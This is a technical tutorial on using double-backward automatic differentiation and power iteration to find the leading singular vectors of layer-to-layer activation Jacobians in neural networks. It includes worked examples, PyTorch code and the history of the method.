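# Computing the top singular vectors of a neural network's activation Jacobian by double-backward automatic differentiation

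## Jacobians between layers, their singular vectors, and why the matrix is not formed

The activation Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives that relates a small change in the values at one layer to the resulting change at a later layer. Its leading singular vectors are the directions in which a small change at the earlier layer changes the later layer most. Researchers use them to find out what a network is sensitive to and, in language models, to change the model's behavior. For a large model the matrix can have billions of entries, but automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program, can multiply the matrix by a vector without storing it. A modest number of these products is often enough to recover the leading singular vectors. One way to compute them is double-backward differentiation, which runs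 a backward pass, the procedure also used to train networks, and then differentiates the result with a second backward pass.

### From a perturbation to a response

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes as a record of the model's evolving state. At a given layer and position, it is a list of $d$ activations, where $d$ is usually several thousand. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, as *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* points out, so $d$ stays the same from the first layer to the last.

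*Power Steering* (Ayyub, 2026) calls the earlier of two chosen layers the source and the later one the target. For a fixed prompt of $T$ tokens, we add a vector $\delta$ of length $d$ to the activations at the source layer, run the rest of the network as usual, and read the activations at the target layer. We write $F(\delta)$ for these target activations, which are $T$ vectors of length $d$ stacked into one column of $Td$ numbers. $F(0)$ is the result of the ordinary run. We can add $\delta$ at a single token position or add the same $\delta$ at all of them, like a bias. Either way, there are $d$ numbers to vary.

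The activation Jacobian is the derivative of this map at the unperturbed run:

$$J = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial \delta}\right|_{\delta = 0}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \delta_j}.$$

The Jacobian $J$ has $Td$ rows and $d$ columns, and for small perturbations $F(\delta) \approx F(0) + J\delta$. It is a stack of $T$ square blocks, one for each target position. If $\delta$ is added at every position, each block is a sum of contributions from its own position and the earlier ones, because attention (the operation that moves information between positions) only draws on the current and earlier positions in these models. The entries of $J$ depend on the prompt, so changing a word changes the matrix.

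The residual stream adds an identity term to each block's Jacobian. A block that receives $h$ and passes on $h + f(h)$ has the Jacobian $I + \partial f/\partial h$, which is the form that *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses for each layer. A perturbation therefore travels on unchanged alongside whatever the block computes from it. The Jacobians multiply across several blocks, and the identity terms give the perturbation a direct path from source to target if the target is read from the residual stream. Ayyub uses the outputs of each layer's feed-forward part before they are added to the stream, so the direct path does not reach the target. "The Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 32" may therefore refer to different matrices, depending on where the activations are read.

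### The directions with the largest response

Any real matrix has a singular value decomposition. For $J$, which has at least as many rows as columns, it reads

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0.$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the left singular vectors $u_i$. Each $v_i$ has $d$ entries and lies at the source, while each $u_i$ has $Td$ entries and lies at the target. Multiplying out gives $Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i$ and $J^{\mathsf T}u_i = \sigma_i v_i$, so a small step along $v_i$ at the source moves the target $\sigma_i$ times as far along $u_i$.

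To see that $v_1$ is the direction with the largest response, take any unit vector $v$ and write it in terms of the right singular vectors, $v = \sum_i c_i v_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2 = 1$. Then

$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}J\,v = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i^2 \le \sigma_1^2,$$

because a weighted average of the $\sigma_i^2$ cannot exceed the largest of them. The choice $v = v_1$ reaches the bound. Among unit vectors at right angles to $v_1$ the same argument picks out $v_2$, and so on down the list. The middle expression also shows where the matrix $J^{\mathsf T}J$ comes in. Applying $J$ and then $J^{\mathsf T}$ to a right singular vector gives

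$$J^{\mathsf T}J\,v_i = J^{\mathsf T}(\sigma_i u_i) = \sigma_i^2 v_i,$$

so the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $J^{\mathsf T}J$, with eigenvalues $\sigma_i^2$. Whoever can find the top eigenvector of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ has $v_1$, and one more product gives the partner at the target, $u_1 = Jv_1/\sigma_1$.

A two-by-two case makes this concrete. Let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\mathsf T}J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

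A unit step along either coordinate produces a response of length 5, so testing the coordinates one at a time would show no difference between them. The eigenvalues of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ are 45 and 5. A unit step along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ produces a response of length $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$, while one along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ produces a response of length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$. The most sensitive direction is a mixture of coordinates, and in a space of several thousand dimensions, testing individual coordinates would not find it.

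Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2019) gave this argument for image generators in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*. There, the source is the short code from which the network generates an image. In a generator of faces, moving the code along the first two right singular vectors changed hair length and the direction the face was turned. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) apply the idea inside a language model and add the leading $v_i$ to its activations as steering vectors, which are meant to change its behaviour.

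The direction $v_1$ that produces the largest change depends on which target positions $J$ includes. When $J$ includes all $T$ positions, the squared length of $Jv$ is the sum of the squared changes over those positions, so a direction that changes one position a lot can rank above one that changes every position a little.

A few leading singular vectors, out of several thousand, are worth computing only if their singular values stand well above the rest. If all the $\sigma_i$ were about equal, rounding error would determine $v_1$. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* gives a theoretical account of how depth drives the singular values apart, so that a few directions dominate. Its experiments use simplified networks with fixed gates, meaning that the pattern of active units does not change, so the paper gives a reason to look for dominant directions in language models but no evidence that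 they exist there.

### Forward mode and reverse mode

Suppose three layers lie between the source and target, with $a = f_1(\delta)$, $b = f_2(a)$ and $F = f_3(b)$. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the Jacobians of these layers, each evaluated at the values from the actual run. The chain rule gives $J = CBA$. Matrix multiplication allows any bracketing, and *Automatic differentiation* (Johnson, 2017) presents the two modes of automatic differentiation as the two ways to bracket this product.

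Forward mode starts from a source-shaped vector $v$ and works from the right:

$$Jv = C\,(B\,(A v)).$$

Forward-mode differentiation computes the Jacobian-vector product (JVP), $Jv$, by going through the layers in the same order as the network. At each layer, it carries a vector the size of that layer, which gives the rate at which the layer's activations change as the source moves along $v$. Once the program has $a$, it can apply $B$ without keeping anything for later. The product $Jv$ is the sum of the columns of $J$ weighted by the entries $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of $v$. If $v$ is 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, $Jv$ is a single column of $J$.

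Reverse mode starts from a target-shaped vector $u$ and works from the left:

$$u^{\mathsf T}J = ((u^{\mathsf T}C)\,B)\,A.$$

In the backward sweep, the program carries a row vector, the derivative of the scalar $u^{\mathsf T}F$ with respect to the activations of the layer it has reached. The sweep uses $C$ first, and $C$ depends on $b$, so the network must run to the end and store its intermediate activations before the sweep can begin. The result is the vector-Jacobian product (VJP). Written as a column, it is $J^{\mathsf T}u$, a weighted sum of the rows of $J$ with the entries of $u$ as weights.

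Neither forward nor reverse mode multiplies two layer matrices together, which keeps the computation for a single product small. For dense layers of width $n$, a matrix times a vector takes about $n^2$ multiplications and a matrix times a matrix about $n^3$. JAX's guide *Forward- and reverse-mode autodiff in JAX* puts a Jacobian-vector or vector-Jacobian product at about three times the arithmetic of evaluating the function once. However, each pass yields only one linear combination of the Jacobian's columns or rows, in which the individual entries are summed together.

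Reverse mode is clearly the better choice for training. The output is a single number, the loss, so the Jacobian has one row and one backward pass computes the entire gradient. This is the backpropagation algorithm, and developers built frameworks around it. Ramesh and colleagues remarked in 2019 that many popular frameworks did not implement forward mode natively, which is the reason to compute a JVP using backward passes.

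### How large the matrix is

Ayyub works in the 5,120-dimensional activation space of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with about 14 billion parameters. For a 100-token prompt, if the input is one vector and the output is the activations at all 100 positions in the target layer, $J$ has 512,000 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 2.6 billion entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes 10.5 GB for one prompt and one pair of layers. The table compares this case with a smaller and a larger one.

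| What goes in and what one reads | Shape of $J$ | Entries | Memory (32-bit) | Forward-mode products to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector in, one target position | 5,120 × 5,120 | 26 million | 105 MB | 5,120 |
| One vector in, 100 target positions | 512,000 × 5,120 | 2.6 billion | 10.5 GB | 5,120 |
| A separate vector at each of 100 positions, all 100 read | 512,000 × 512,000 | 262 billion | 1.05 TB | 512,000 |

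Forward mode fills the matrix column by column and reverse mode row by row. JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook* therefore recommends forward mode for "tall" Jacobians, with more outputs than inputs, and reverse mode for "wide" ones. The table's middle case has a hundred times as many outputs as inputs, so forward mode needs 5,120 products and reverse mode 512,000. Processing many vectors at once saves time but hardly changes the amount of arithmetic. The Jacobian in the table's bottom row is impractical to form for most purposes. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of stability in language models that reason step by step, rules out the full-sequence Jacobian because of the memory it would need and computes local Jacobians instead, one sub-block at a time.

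Building up $J^{\mathsf T}J$ instead of $J$ would avoid the 10.5 GB but still take thousands of passes through the model. $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is only 5,120 by 5,120 however long the prompt is, and a standard eigenvalue routine can handle it. But if one wants only $v_1$, which is a list of 5,120 numbers, most of the work would go into computing other directions.

Forming the matrix is sensible in some cases, most clearly when $d$ is small. Ramesh and colleagues traced paths through codes of at most a few hundred dimensions by computing all of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ at each step and decomposing it, though they judged it impractical to compute a full Jacobian at every training step.

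Forming the matrix can also be reasonable when only one target position is read. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last block of four language models, including Qwen3-14B, always from one token position to the next. They used 8 positions in each of 96 prompts, which gave 768 matrices per model. Each matrix for Qwen3-14B has 5,120 rows, so that model alone required nearly four million rows, which is still a lot of computation. They used the matrices to compare the top 100 singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the average matrix. A handful of leading singular vectors would not have shown the shape of the whole singular-value curve.

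Needing the full spectrum can be reason enough to form the matrix. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, requires $\sigma_d$ as well as $\sigma_1$. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports it from 1,000 Jacobians at each of 32 layers, with $d$ = 4,096 for the Llama and OLMo models. The computation is manageable because each Jacobian covers only one block, which processes a single token. With no other tokens to attend to, the matrices omit any effect a perturbation has through other positions. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses the spectrum to measure how many dimensions are involved in predicting the next token. It decomposes a modified Jacobian of the entire model, one that reproduces the model's output almost exactly at the given input.

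To find only the leading singular vectors, the method starts with a backward pass, which every framework supplies, to turn a target-shaped vector $u$ into the VJP $J^{\mathsf T}u$. Because $J^{\mathsf T}u$ is linear in $u$, differentiating it with respect to $u$ in a second backward pass gives the JVP $Jv$. One more VJP turns $Jv$ into $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$. Power iteration repeats this product, rescaling the vector to unit length each time, until it converges to $v_1$.

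## How two backward passes give a Jacobian-vector product, and why the dummy vector can take any value

One slow way to get $Jv$ from backward passes is to compute the rows of $J$ one at a time and take the dot product of each with $v$. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) writes out this version. It takes one backward pass per output, or 512,000 for the 100-token prompt in Qwen3-14B, while the double-backward method takes two.

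### The derivation

Fix the prompt and the perturbation, so that $J$ is a constant matrix. The dummy vector $u$ is target-shaped and $v$ is source-shaped. The first backward pass computes

$$g(u) = J^{\mathsf T}u.$$

In training, $u$ is a given and $g$ is the answer. Here $u$ is a variable and $g$ is a function of it. The dot product of $g(u)$ with $v$ is a single number:

$$s(u) = g(u)\cdot v = (J^{\mathsf T}u)^{\mathsf T}v = u^{\mathsf T}Jv = u\cdot(Jv).$$

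Written out entry by entry, $s(u) = \sum_k u_k\,(Jv)_k$. Raising $u_k$ by one unit raises $s$ by $(Jv)_k$, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is

$$\nabla_u\, s = Jv.$$

Since $s$ is a scalar, a second backward pass can compute this gradient. The right-hand side does not contain $u$ because $s$ is linear in $u$, so its gradient in $u$ is constant. Any value of $u$ therefore works, including $u = 0$.

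Balestriero and Baraniuk prove the same result in their appendix without using the scalar. A backward pass through any function multiplies the incoming vector by the transpose of that function's Jacobian. The Jacobian of $g$ with respect to $u$ is the constant matrix $J^{\mathsf T}$, so a backward pass through $g$ multiplies $v$ by $(J^{\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T} = J$.

The double-backward method depends on the backward pass being linear in the vector that enters it. *Decomposing reverse-mode automatic differentiation* (2021) explains this linearity by splitting reverse mode into the forward-mode rules for the basic operations and a transposition step. At given activations, a forward-mode rule is a linear map from input changes to output changes, even if the operation itself is nonlinear. Reverse mode transposes that map, and the transpose of a linear map is linear. JAX implements reverse mode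 this way, so only its linear operations need transposition rules.

### A two-by-two example

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1x_2,\; x_1^2)$ at the point $(2, 3)$. The two inputs stand for the source activations and the two outputs for the target activations. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} x_2 & x_1 \\ 2x_1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $v = (1, -1)$, ordinary multiplication gives $Jv = (3 - 2,\; 4) = (1, 4)$. As a check, moving the input from $(2, 3)$ to $(2.01, 2.99)$ changes the output by $(0.0099,\; 0.0401)$, which is close to one hundredth of $(1, 4)$.

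To get the same vector from backward passes, start with the first pass:

$$g(u) = J^{\mathsf T}u = (3u_1 + 4u_2,\; 2u_1).$$

The dot product with $v$ is $3u_1 + 4u_2 - 2u_1 = u_1 + 4u_2$. Its gradient with respect to $u$ is the vector of coefficients, $(1, 4)$. The table repeats the calculation for three choices of the dummy vector. Its last column gives the gradient of the same scalar with respect to $x$ instead of $u$.

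| Dummy $u$ | First pass $g(u)$ | Scalar $s$ | Gradient with respect to $u$ | Gradient with respect to $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $0$ | $(1, 4)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(7, 2)$ | $5$ | $(1, 4)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $(7, -5)$ | $(1, 14)$ | $-13$ | $(1, 4)$ | $(-17, 7)$ |

In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework, the calculation takes five lines:

```python
x = torch.tensor([2., 3.], requires_grad=True)
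f = torch.stack([x[0] * x[1], x[0] ** 2])
u = torch.zeros(2, requires_grad=True)
g, = torch.autograd.grad(f, x, grad_outputs=u, create_graph=True)      # (0, 0)
jv, = torch.autograd.grad(g, u, grad_outputs=torch.tensor([1., -1.]))  # (1, 4)
```

The code passes $v$ as the incoming gradient of the second call instead of forming $s$ explicitly. This has the same effect as taking the dot product with $v$ first.

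The result still depends on the point at which $f$ is differentiated. At $(1, 3)$ the Jacobian is $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, and the same $v$ gives $(2, 2)$. In a language model, a new prompt therefore needs a new forward run. The code in *Power Steering* sets both $\delta$ and $u$ to zero, but only the choice of $\delta$ affects the result. Setting $\delta = 0$ selects the Jacobian of the unperturbed model, and a different $\delta$ would give a different matrix.

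### Why no second derivatives appear

Differentiating twice normally produces second derivatives, and the last column of the table contains them. Before the numbers go in, the scalar of the example is

$$s(x, u) = u_1(x_2 - x_1) + 2u_2x_1,$$

and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(2u_2 - u_1,\; u_1)$. This gradient depends on $u$ and vanishes at $u = 0$. It measures how $Jv$ changes as $x$ moves, weighted by $u$, so it describes the curvature of $f$.

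JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook* uses a gradient of this kind on purpose. To compute the product of $v$ with the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of a scalar function, it takes the function's gradient, forms the dot product with $v$ and differentiates the result with respect to $x$. The code looks almost the same as the code for a JVP, except that the second call differentiates with respect to a different variable.

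Both results fit into one formula. Let $L(x, u) = u\cdot f(x)$, treat $x$ and $u$ together as the variables, and multiply the Hessian of $L$ by a vector with $v$ in the $x$ part and zeros in the $u$ part:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sum_k u_k \nabla^2 f_k & J^{\mathsf T} \\ J & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sum_k u_k \nabla^2 f_k\, v \\ Jv \end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper half is the gradient of $s$ with respect to $x$, which involves the second derivatives of every output. The lower half is the gradient of $s$ with respect to $u$. It involves only first derivatives of $f$, because each term of $L$ has a single factor of $u$. Differentiating $L$ by $u$ removes that factor, and differentiating by $x$ then gives a first derivative of $f$.

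The formula also suggests a practical reason to prefer $u = 0$. If a programmer names the wrong variable in the second call, the call returns all zeros when the dummy is zero, which is easy to notice. With a dummy of ones, the same mistake in the example returns $(1, 1)$, which looks reasonable.

### One layer, traced through both passes

Now let the source activations $a$ pass through a linear layer and a nonlinearity $\phi$, which acts on each entry separately:

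$$h = W(a + \delta) + b, \qquad F = \phi(h).$$

The Jacobian with respect to $\delta$ is $J = \mathrm{diag}(\phi'(h))\,W$. The forward run stores $h$, or whatever else the program needs to compute $\phi'(h)$ later. Writing $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the first backward pass goes from the target to the source in two steps:

$$p = \phi'(h)\odot u, \qquad g = W^{\mathsf T}p.$$

The second backward pass starts at $g$ with $v$ as its incoming gradient and works back to $u$. It undoes the steps in reverse order, replacing each matrix by its transpose:

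$$q = Wv, \qquad Jv = \phi'(h)\odot q.$$

The second pass uses $W$ and $\phi'(h)$, and it does not use $\phi''$. In the step $p = \phi'(h)\odot u$, the numbers $\phi'(h)$ are coefficients of $u$, so differentiating $p$ with respect to $u$ gives back $\phi'(h)$. The second derivative comes in only when the program differentiates the coefficients themselves. The gradient of $s$ with respect to $h$ is

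$$\phi''(h)\odot u\odot(Wv),$$

and it travels back through $W^{\mathsf T}$ to $\delta$. The call for the gradient with respect to $u$ does not need that branch.

Networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) are a useful test of this argument. A ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its first derivative is therefore 1 or 0, and its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. If the JVP depended on $\phi''$, it would fail in such a network. What the second pass actually uses is the pattern of ones and zeros. Balestriero and Baraniuk write the Jacobian of a complete ReLU network as

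$$J = Q_LW_L \cdots Q_2W_2\,Q_1W_1,$$

where each $Q_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The second backward pass multiplies $v$ by $W_1$, sets the entries of the inactive units to zero, multiplies by $W_2$, and so on to the target. At an input of exactly zero, the framework has to supply a value for the derivative, usually 0, and both passes use the same one.

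For smooth nonlinearities, $\phi''$ is not zero, but it does not enter the calculation. Attention and normalisation mix several activations, so their local Jacobians are not diagonal. These Jacobians are still fixed matrices once the forward pass has finished, and the first backward pass multiplies the incoming vector by their transposes.

The second pass applies the layers in the same order as forward mode. With three layers and $J = CBA$, the first pass computes $A^{\mathsf T}(B^{\mathsf T}(C^{\mathsf T}u))$. The second pass goes back through these operations and computes $C(B(Av))$, the forward-mode bracketing from the previous section. It therefore does the arithmetic of a forward-mode JVP, even though the program only has rules for backward passes. The first pass is extra work, needed only to record the operations that the second pass reverses.

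### What the framework records when u is zero

The second backward pass works even when $u = 0$ and the first pass returns a vector of zeros, because it needs the slope of $g$, not its value. For example, the function $3t$ is zero at $t = 0$, but its slope there is 3. The program gets the slope of $g$ from the record of how it computed $g$.

Frameworks such as PyTorch keep this record as a computation graph, which lists the operations performed, with links to their inputs and the values needed by their derivative rules. A normal backward pass adds nothing to the graph, because ordinary training does not need to differentiate that pass. With the option `create_graph=True`, PyTorch also records the operations of the backward pass. In the layer above, it records a multiplication of $u$ by $\phi'(h)$, followed by a multiplication by $W^{\mathsf T}$. The saved values $\phi'(h)$ and $W$ are the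 same whether or not $u$ is zero. The program must mark $u$ as a variable, with `requires_grad=True`, before the first pass. Otherwise PyTorch treats $u$ as a constant, and the second pass cannot differentiate with respect to it.

PyTorch's `torch.autograd.functional.jvp` computes a JVP in this way. Its documentation calls the method "the backward of the backward" and describes forward mode as faster. In the source code, the dummy is a tuple of zero tensors shaped like the outputs. The first gradient call uses these zeros as the incoming gradient and sets `create_graph=True`. The second call differentiates the result with respect to the zeros, with $v$ as the incoming gradient.

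A comment in PyTorch's source explains why the dummy vector is set to zeros: "The backward is linear so the value of grad_outputs is not important". It adds that the value does not appear in the graph of the second pass and only has to be free of infinite or undefined numbers. This is the same argument as in the derivation, except that the derivation does not include the requirement that the numbers be finite and defined.

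The TensorFlow code in Ramesh and colleagues' paper uses a dummy vector of ones and computes the same product. Their derivation holds the network's input constant while $u$ varies, which keeps $J$ fixed in $g(u) = J^{\mathsf T}u$.

### When the value of u does matter

The derivative of a function is always a linear map, but a backward pass in software does not always compute the derivative. Frameworks let users write their own backward rules and attach hooks, which are functions that modify gradients during the backward pass. If a custom rule or hook is not linear in the incoming gradient, the result of the second pass can depend on the dummy vector $u$.

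Gradient clipping, which limits the size of gradients to stabilise training, is a common case. Suppose a hook at the target of the two-by-two example limits each entry of the incoming gradient to the range from $-1$ to $1$. The scalar becomes

$$s(u) = \mathrm{clip}(u_1) + 4\,\mathrm{clip}(u_2).$$

At $u = 0$ the clipping is inactive and the gradient is still $(1, 4)$. At $u = (7, -5)$ both entries lie outside the range, so the clipped value doesn't change with $u$ and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. Zero is therefore a better choice here than a large dummy vector, but the hook still causes an error when power iteration feeds $Jv = (1, 4)$ into another backward pass. The hook clips this vector to $(1, 1)$, so the pass returns $(7, 2)$ instead of the correct $J^{\mathsf T}Jv = (19, 2)$. It is safer to remove such hooks before computing either product.

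Some training methods quantise gradients, rounding them to a coarse grid to reduce memory use or communication, and this causes a different problem. A rounded value is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A framework that differentiates the rounding step literally will return zero for $Jv$, whatever the value of $u$. Some implementations treat rounding as the identity when they differentiate it, so the second pass returns $Jv$ as if there had been no rounding.

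Quantised weights do not break the argument in the same way. If the backward rule multiplies the gradient by a rounded $W$, it is still linear in $u$, and the two backward passes give the Jacobian-vector product of the network with rounded weights. Ordinary floating-point rounding is not exactly linear, but frameworks do not differentiate it.

Linearity guarantees that the result does not depend on $u$, but the result can still be wrong. A hook that doubles every gradient is linear, and with it the example returns $(2, 8)$ for every $u$. Repeating the calculation with another dummy vector would detect an active clipping rule but not this error. Comparing the result with a small step in the forward direction, as in the example, would detect both.

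The condition on infinite and undefined numbers matters in the first pass, where the algebra assumes that $J^{\mathsf T}u$ exists. If an entry of $u$ is infinite and the corresponding entry of $J$ is zero, their floating-point product is NaN, which marks an undefined number. Adding two infinities with opposite signs also gives NaN. In exact algebra the coefficients of $u$ would be unaffected, but a program may carry the NaN into a later operation or stop at a check for invalid values. Very large finite entries can also overflow to infinity during the pass, particularly in 16-bit formats with a narrow range. A dummy of zeros avoids these problems as long as the stored activations and derivatives are finite.

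### Where the method came from

Research on second derivatives had already produced the closely related Hessian-vector product. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, wanted to multiply the Hessian of a network's error by a vector without storing the Hessian. His solution uses the operator

$$\mathcal R_v\{f(w)\} = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial r} f(w + rv)\right|_{r=0},$$

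which gives the rate of change of $f$ as the weights $w$ move along $v$. Applying it to the equations that compute the gradient gives the Hessian times $v$, at about the cost of one more gradient evaluation. *Exact Calculation of the Product of the Hessian Matrix of Feed-Forward Network* likewise describes a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of variables, as it does for the gradient.

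Applying the R-operator to the network's output instead of its gradient gives $Jv$. This is forward-mode differentiation, and a framework needs a separate rule for each operation to run it. In *R operator for fast exact multiplication by Hessian*, a message from December 2010, Bergstra proposed adding the operator to Theano, an early framework for building and differentiating mathematical expressions. He mentioned its role in Hessian-free optimisation, a training method that uses curvature. Theano later had separate operators for JVPs and VJPs.

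In a blog post of June 2017, Townsend showed that two VJPs can compute a JVP. The idea arose from a discussion about whether forward mode was useful enough to implement in Autograd, a differentiation library for Python. One use discussed was multiplying by the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian, because this multiplication requires a JVP. On a test function of three nested sines, the double-backward version gave the same numbers as Theano's own JVP operator, and the two programs compiled to the same computation graph.

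In Townsend's Theano version, the dummy vector never had a value. Theano builds an expression before evaluating it, and the dummy was a symbol in that expression that dropped out of the graph for $Jv$, so the finished program took only $x$ and $v$ as inputs. Autograd has to run a function to record it, and Townsend noted that the method would be less efficient there. Slides from a University of Toronto course similarly describe composing two VJPs as efficient only in a framework that optimises computations aggressively, such as JAX.

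Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used the method for Jacobians from an image to a hidden layer of a classifier. They were looking for small changes to an image that disturb the hidden layer strongly. In Algorithm 3 they take a source-shaped vector $v_1$ and a target-shaped vector $v_2$ (neither is a singular vector in their notation) and compute

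$$J^{\mathsf T}v_2 = \nabla_x\,\langle v_2, f_i(x)\rangle, \qquad g(v_2) = \langle J^{\mathsf T}v_2, v_1\rangle, \qquad Jv_1 = \nabla_{v_2}\, g\,\big|_{v_2 = 0},$$

where $f_i$ is the map from the image to the chosen layer. The last formula explicitly evaluates the gradient at the zero vector. Their $v_2$ has two roles, as the vector whose VJP the algorithm returns and as the dummy variable for the JVP.

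Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the method. Ramesh and colleagues name Townsend as the first to describe it. Balestriero and Baraniuk cite a 2017 discussion between Townsend and two others about calling TensorFlow's gradient function twice. Townsend thought specialists in automatic differentiation quite likely already knew the trick, and he asked readers for a reference. Khrulkov and Oseledets call their approach well known and attribute it to Pearlmutter.

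The attribution to Pearlmutter is fair for the product but less exact for the procedure, because his R-operator works forward through the equations, while Algorithm 3 uses only gradients. The block formula for $L(x, u) = u\cdot f(x)$ connects the two methods by showing that the $u$ part of a Hessian-vector product of $L$ contains $Jv$. Pearlmutter's method could therefore have produced the same vector in 1994, though for a function with extra variables that nobody training a network would have had a reason to add.

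## Assembling the product JᵀJv inside a language model

In the two-by-two example, the code had direct access to the function's input and output. In a language model, the source and target activations are intermediate values, so the program has to insert $\delta$ at one layer and read $F$ at another. PyTorch's forward hooks can do both. A forward hook is a function that runs after a module finishes and can replace or copy the module's output.

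### The four steps

In March 2026 Ayyub published a loop that computes $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$ in four steps and then normalises the result. The version below does the same calculation, with `source` and `target` as the chosen modules and `grad` short for `torch.autograd.grad`:

```python
model.eval().requires_grad_(False)
delta = torch.zeros(d, requires_grad=True)
v = torch.randn(d)
v = v / v.norm()

saved = {}
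source.register_forward_hook(lambda mod, inp, out: out + delta)
target.register_forward_hook(lambda mod, inp, out: saved.update(F=out))

# 1. Forward pass with a zero perturbation
model(prompt)
F = saved["F"]                                            # (1, T, d)

# 2. VJP with a dummy vector, recorded
u = torch.zeros_like(F, requires_grad=True)               # (1, T, d)
g, = grad(F, delta, grad_outputs=u, create_graph=True)    # (d,)       J^T u

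# 3. Differentiate the VJP with respect to the dummy
jv, = grad(g, u, grad_outputs=v)                          # (1, T, d)  J v

# 4. A second VJP, with Jv held fixed
jtjv, = grad(F, delta, grad_outputs=jv.detach())          # (d,)       J^T J v
v = jtjv / jtjv.norm()
```

In step 1, adding $\delta = 0$ leaves the activations unchanged but gives PyTorch a variable to track. The forward graph begins at the source because nothing earlier depends on $\delta$. Between the source and the target, PyTorch must keep the intermediate values needed to compute derivatives. The layers after the target are not needed, so a program can save time by stopping the forward pass there.

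Step 2 reads those saved values and, because of `create_graph=True`, records its own operations in a second graph. The flag also stops PyTorch from freeing the forward graph's saved values after the pass. Without them, step 4 would fail with the "backward through the graph a second time" error reported in the forum thread *The design of torch.autograd.functional.jacobian*. The dummy can be zero because the method uses only the slope of $g$.

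Step 3 goes through the second graph from $g$ back to $u$ and frees that graph's saved values. It does not free the forward graph's values, since $u$ is not an input to the forward run. Every operation in the second graph needs its own derivative rule. In another forum thread, *Computing Jacobian Vector Product (jvp) using nn.DataParallel*, similar code with a zero dummy failed at this step because PyTorch had no such rule for the backward pass of synchronised batch normalisation.

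Step 4 is an ordinary VJP and needs only the forward graph. Ayyub's code writes it as a scalar: it multiplies $F$ by $Jv$ entry by entry, sums the products and differentiates the sum with respect to $\delta$. This gives the right answer only if $Jv$ counts as a constant. If PyTorch had a record of how $Jv$ depends on $\delta$, the product rule would add a second term:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\big(F\cdot Jv\big) = J^{\mathsf T}Jv + \left(\frac{\partial (Jv)}{\partial\delta}\right)^{\!\mathsf T}F.$$

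In the two-by-two example with $v = (1, -1)$, the output is $F = (6, 4)$ and the extra term is $(2, 6)$, so the code would return $(21, 8)$ instead of $(19, 2)$. Calling `detach()` keeps the numbers in $Jv$ and drops the record. In the published loop, detaching is a precaution, because step 3 runs without `create_graph=True` and its result has no record. Passing $Jv$ through `grad_outputs`, as above, also avoids the extra term.

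### Building the graphs once

Power iteration changes $v$ in every round, but the program never adds $v$ to the activations. It uses $v$ only as the incoming gradient in step 3. The perturbation stays at zero, so $F$, $J$ and the graph of $J^{\mathsf T}u$ are the same in every round. Ayyub's loop nevertheless creates a new $\delta$, runs the model and repeats the first VJP each time. It is enough to do steps 1 and 2 once and repeat the other two:

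```python
for _ in range(num_iters):
    jv,   = grad(g, u, grad_outputs=v, retain_graph=True)
    jtjv, = grad(F, delta, grad_outputs=jv, retain_graph=True)
    v = jtjv / jtjv.norm()
```

The option `retain_graph=True` keeps the saved values for the next round. Each round now takes two backward passes, instead of the one forward and three backward passes in the published loop. The forum post *Efficient computation with multiple grad_output's in autograd.grad* also reuses a graph this way, to build a whole Jacobian. It computes one VJP, then differentiates it with respect to the dummy once for each basis vector to get one column at a time.

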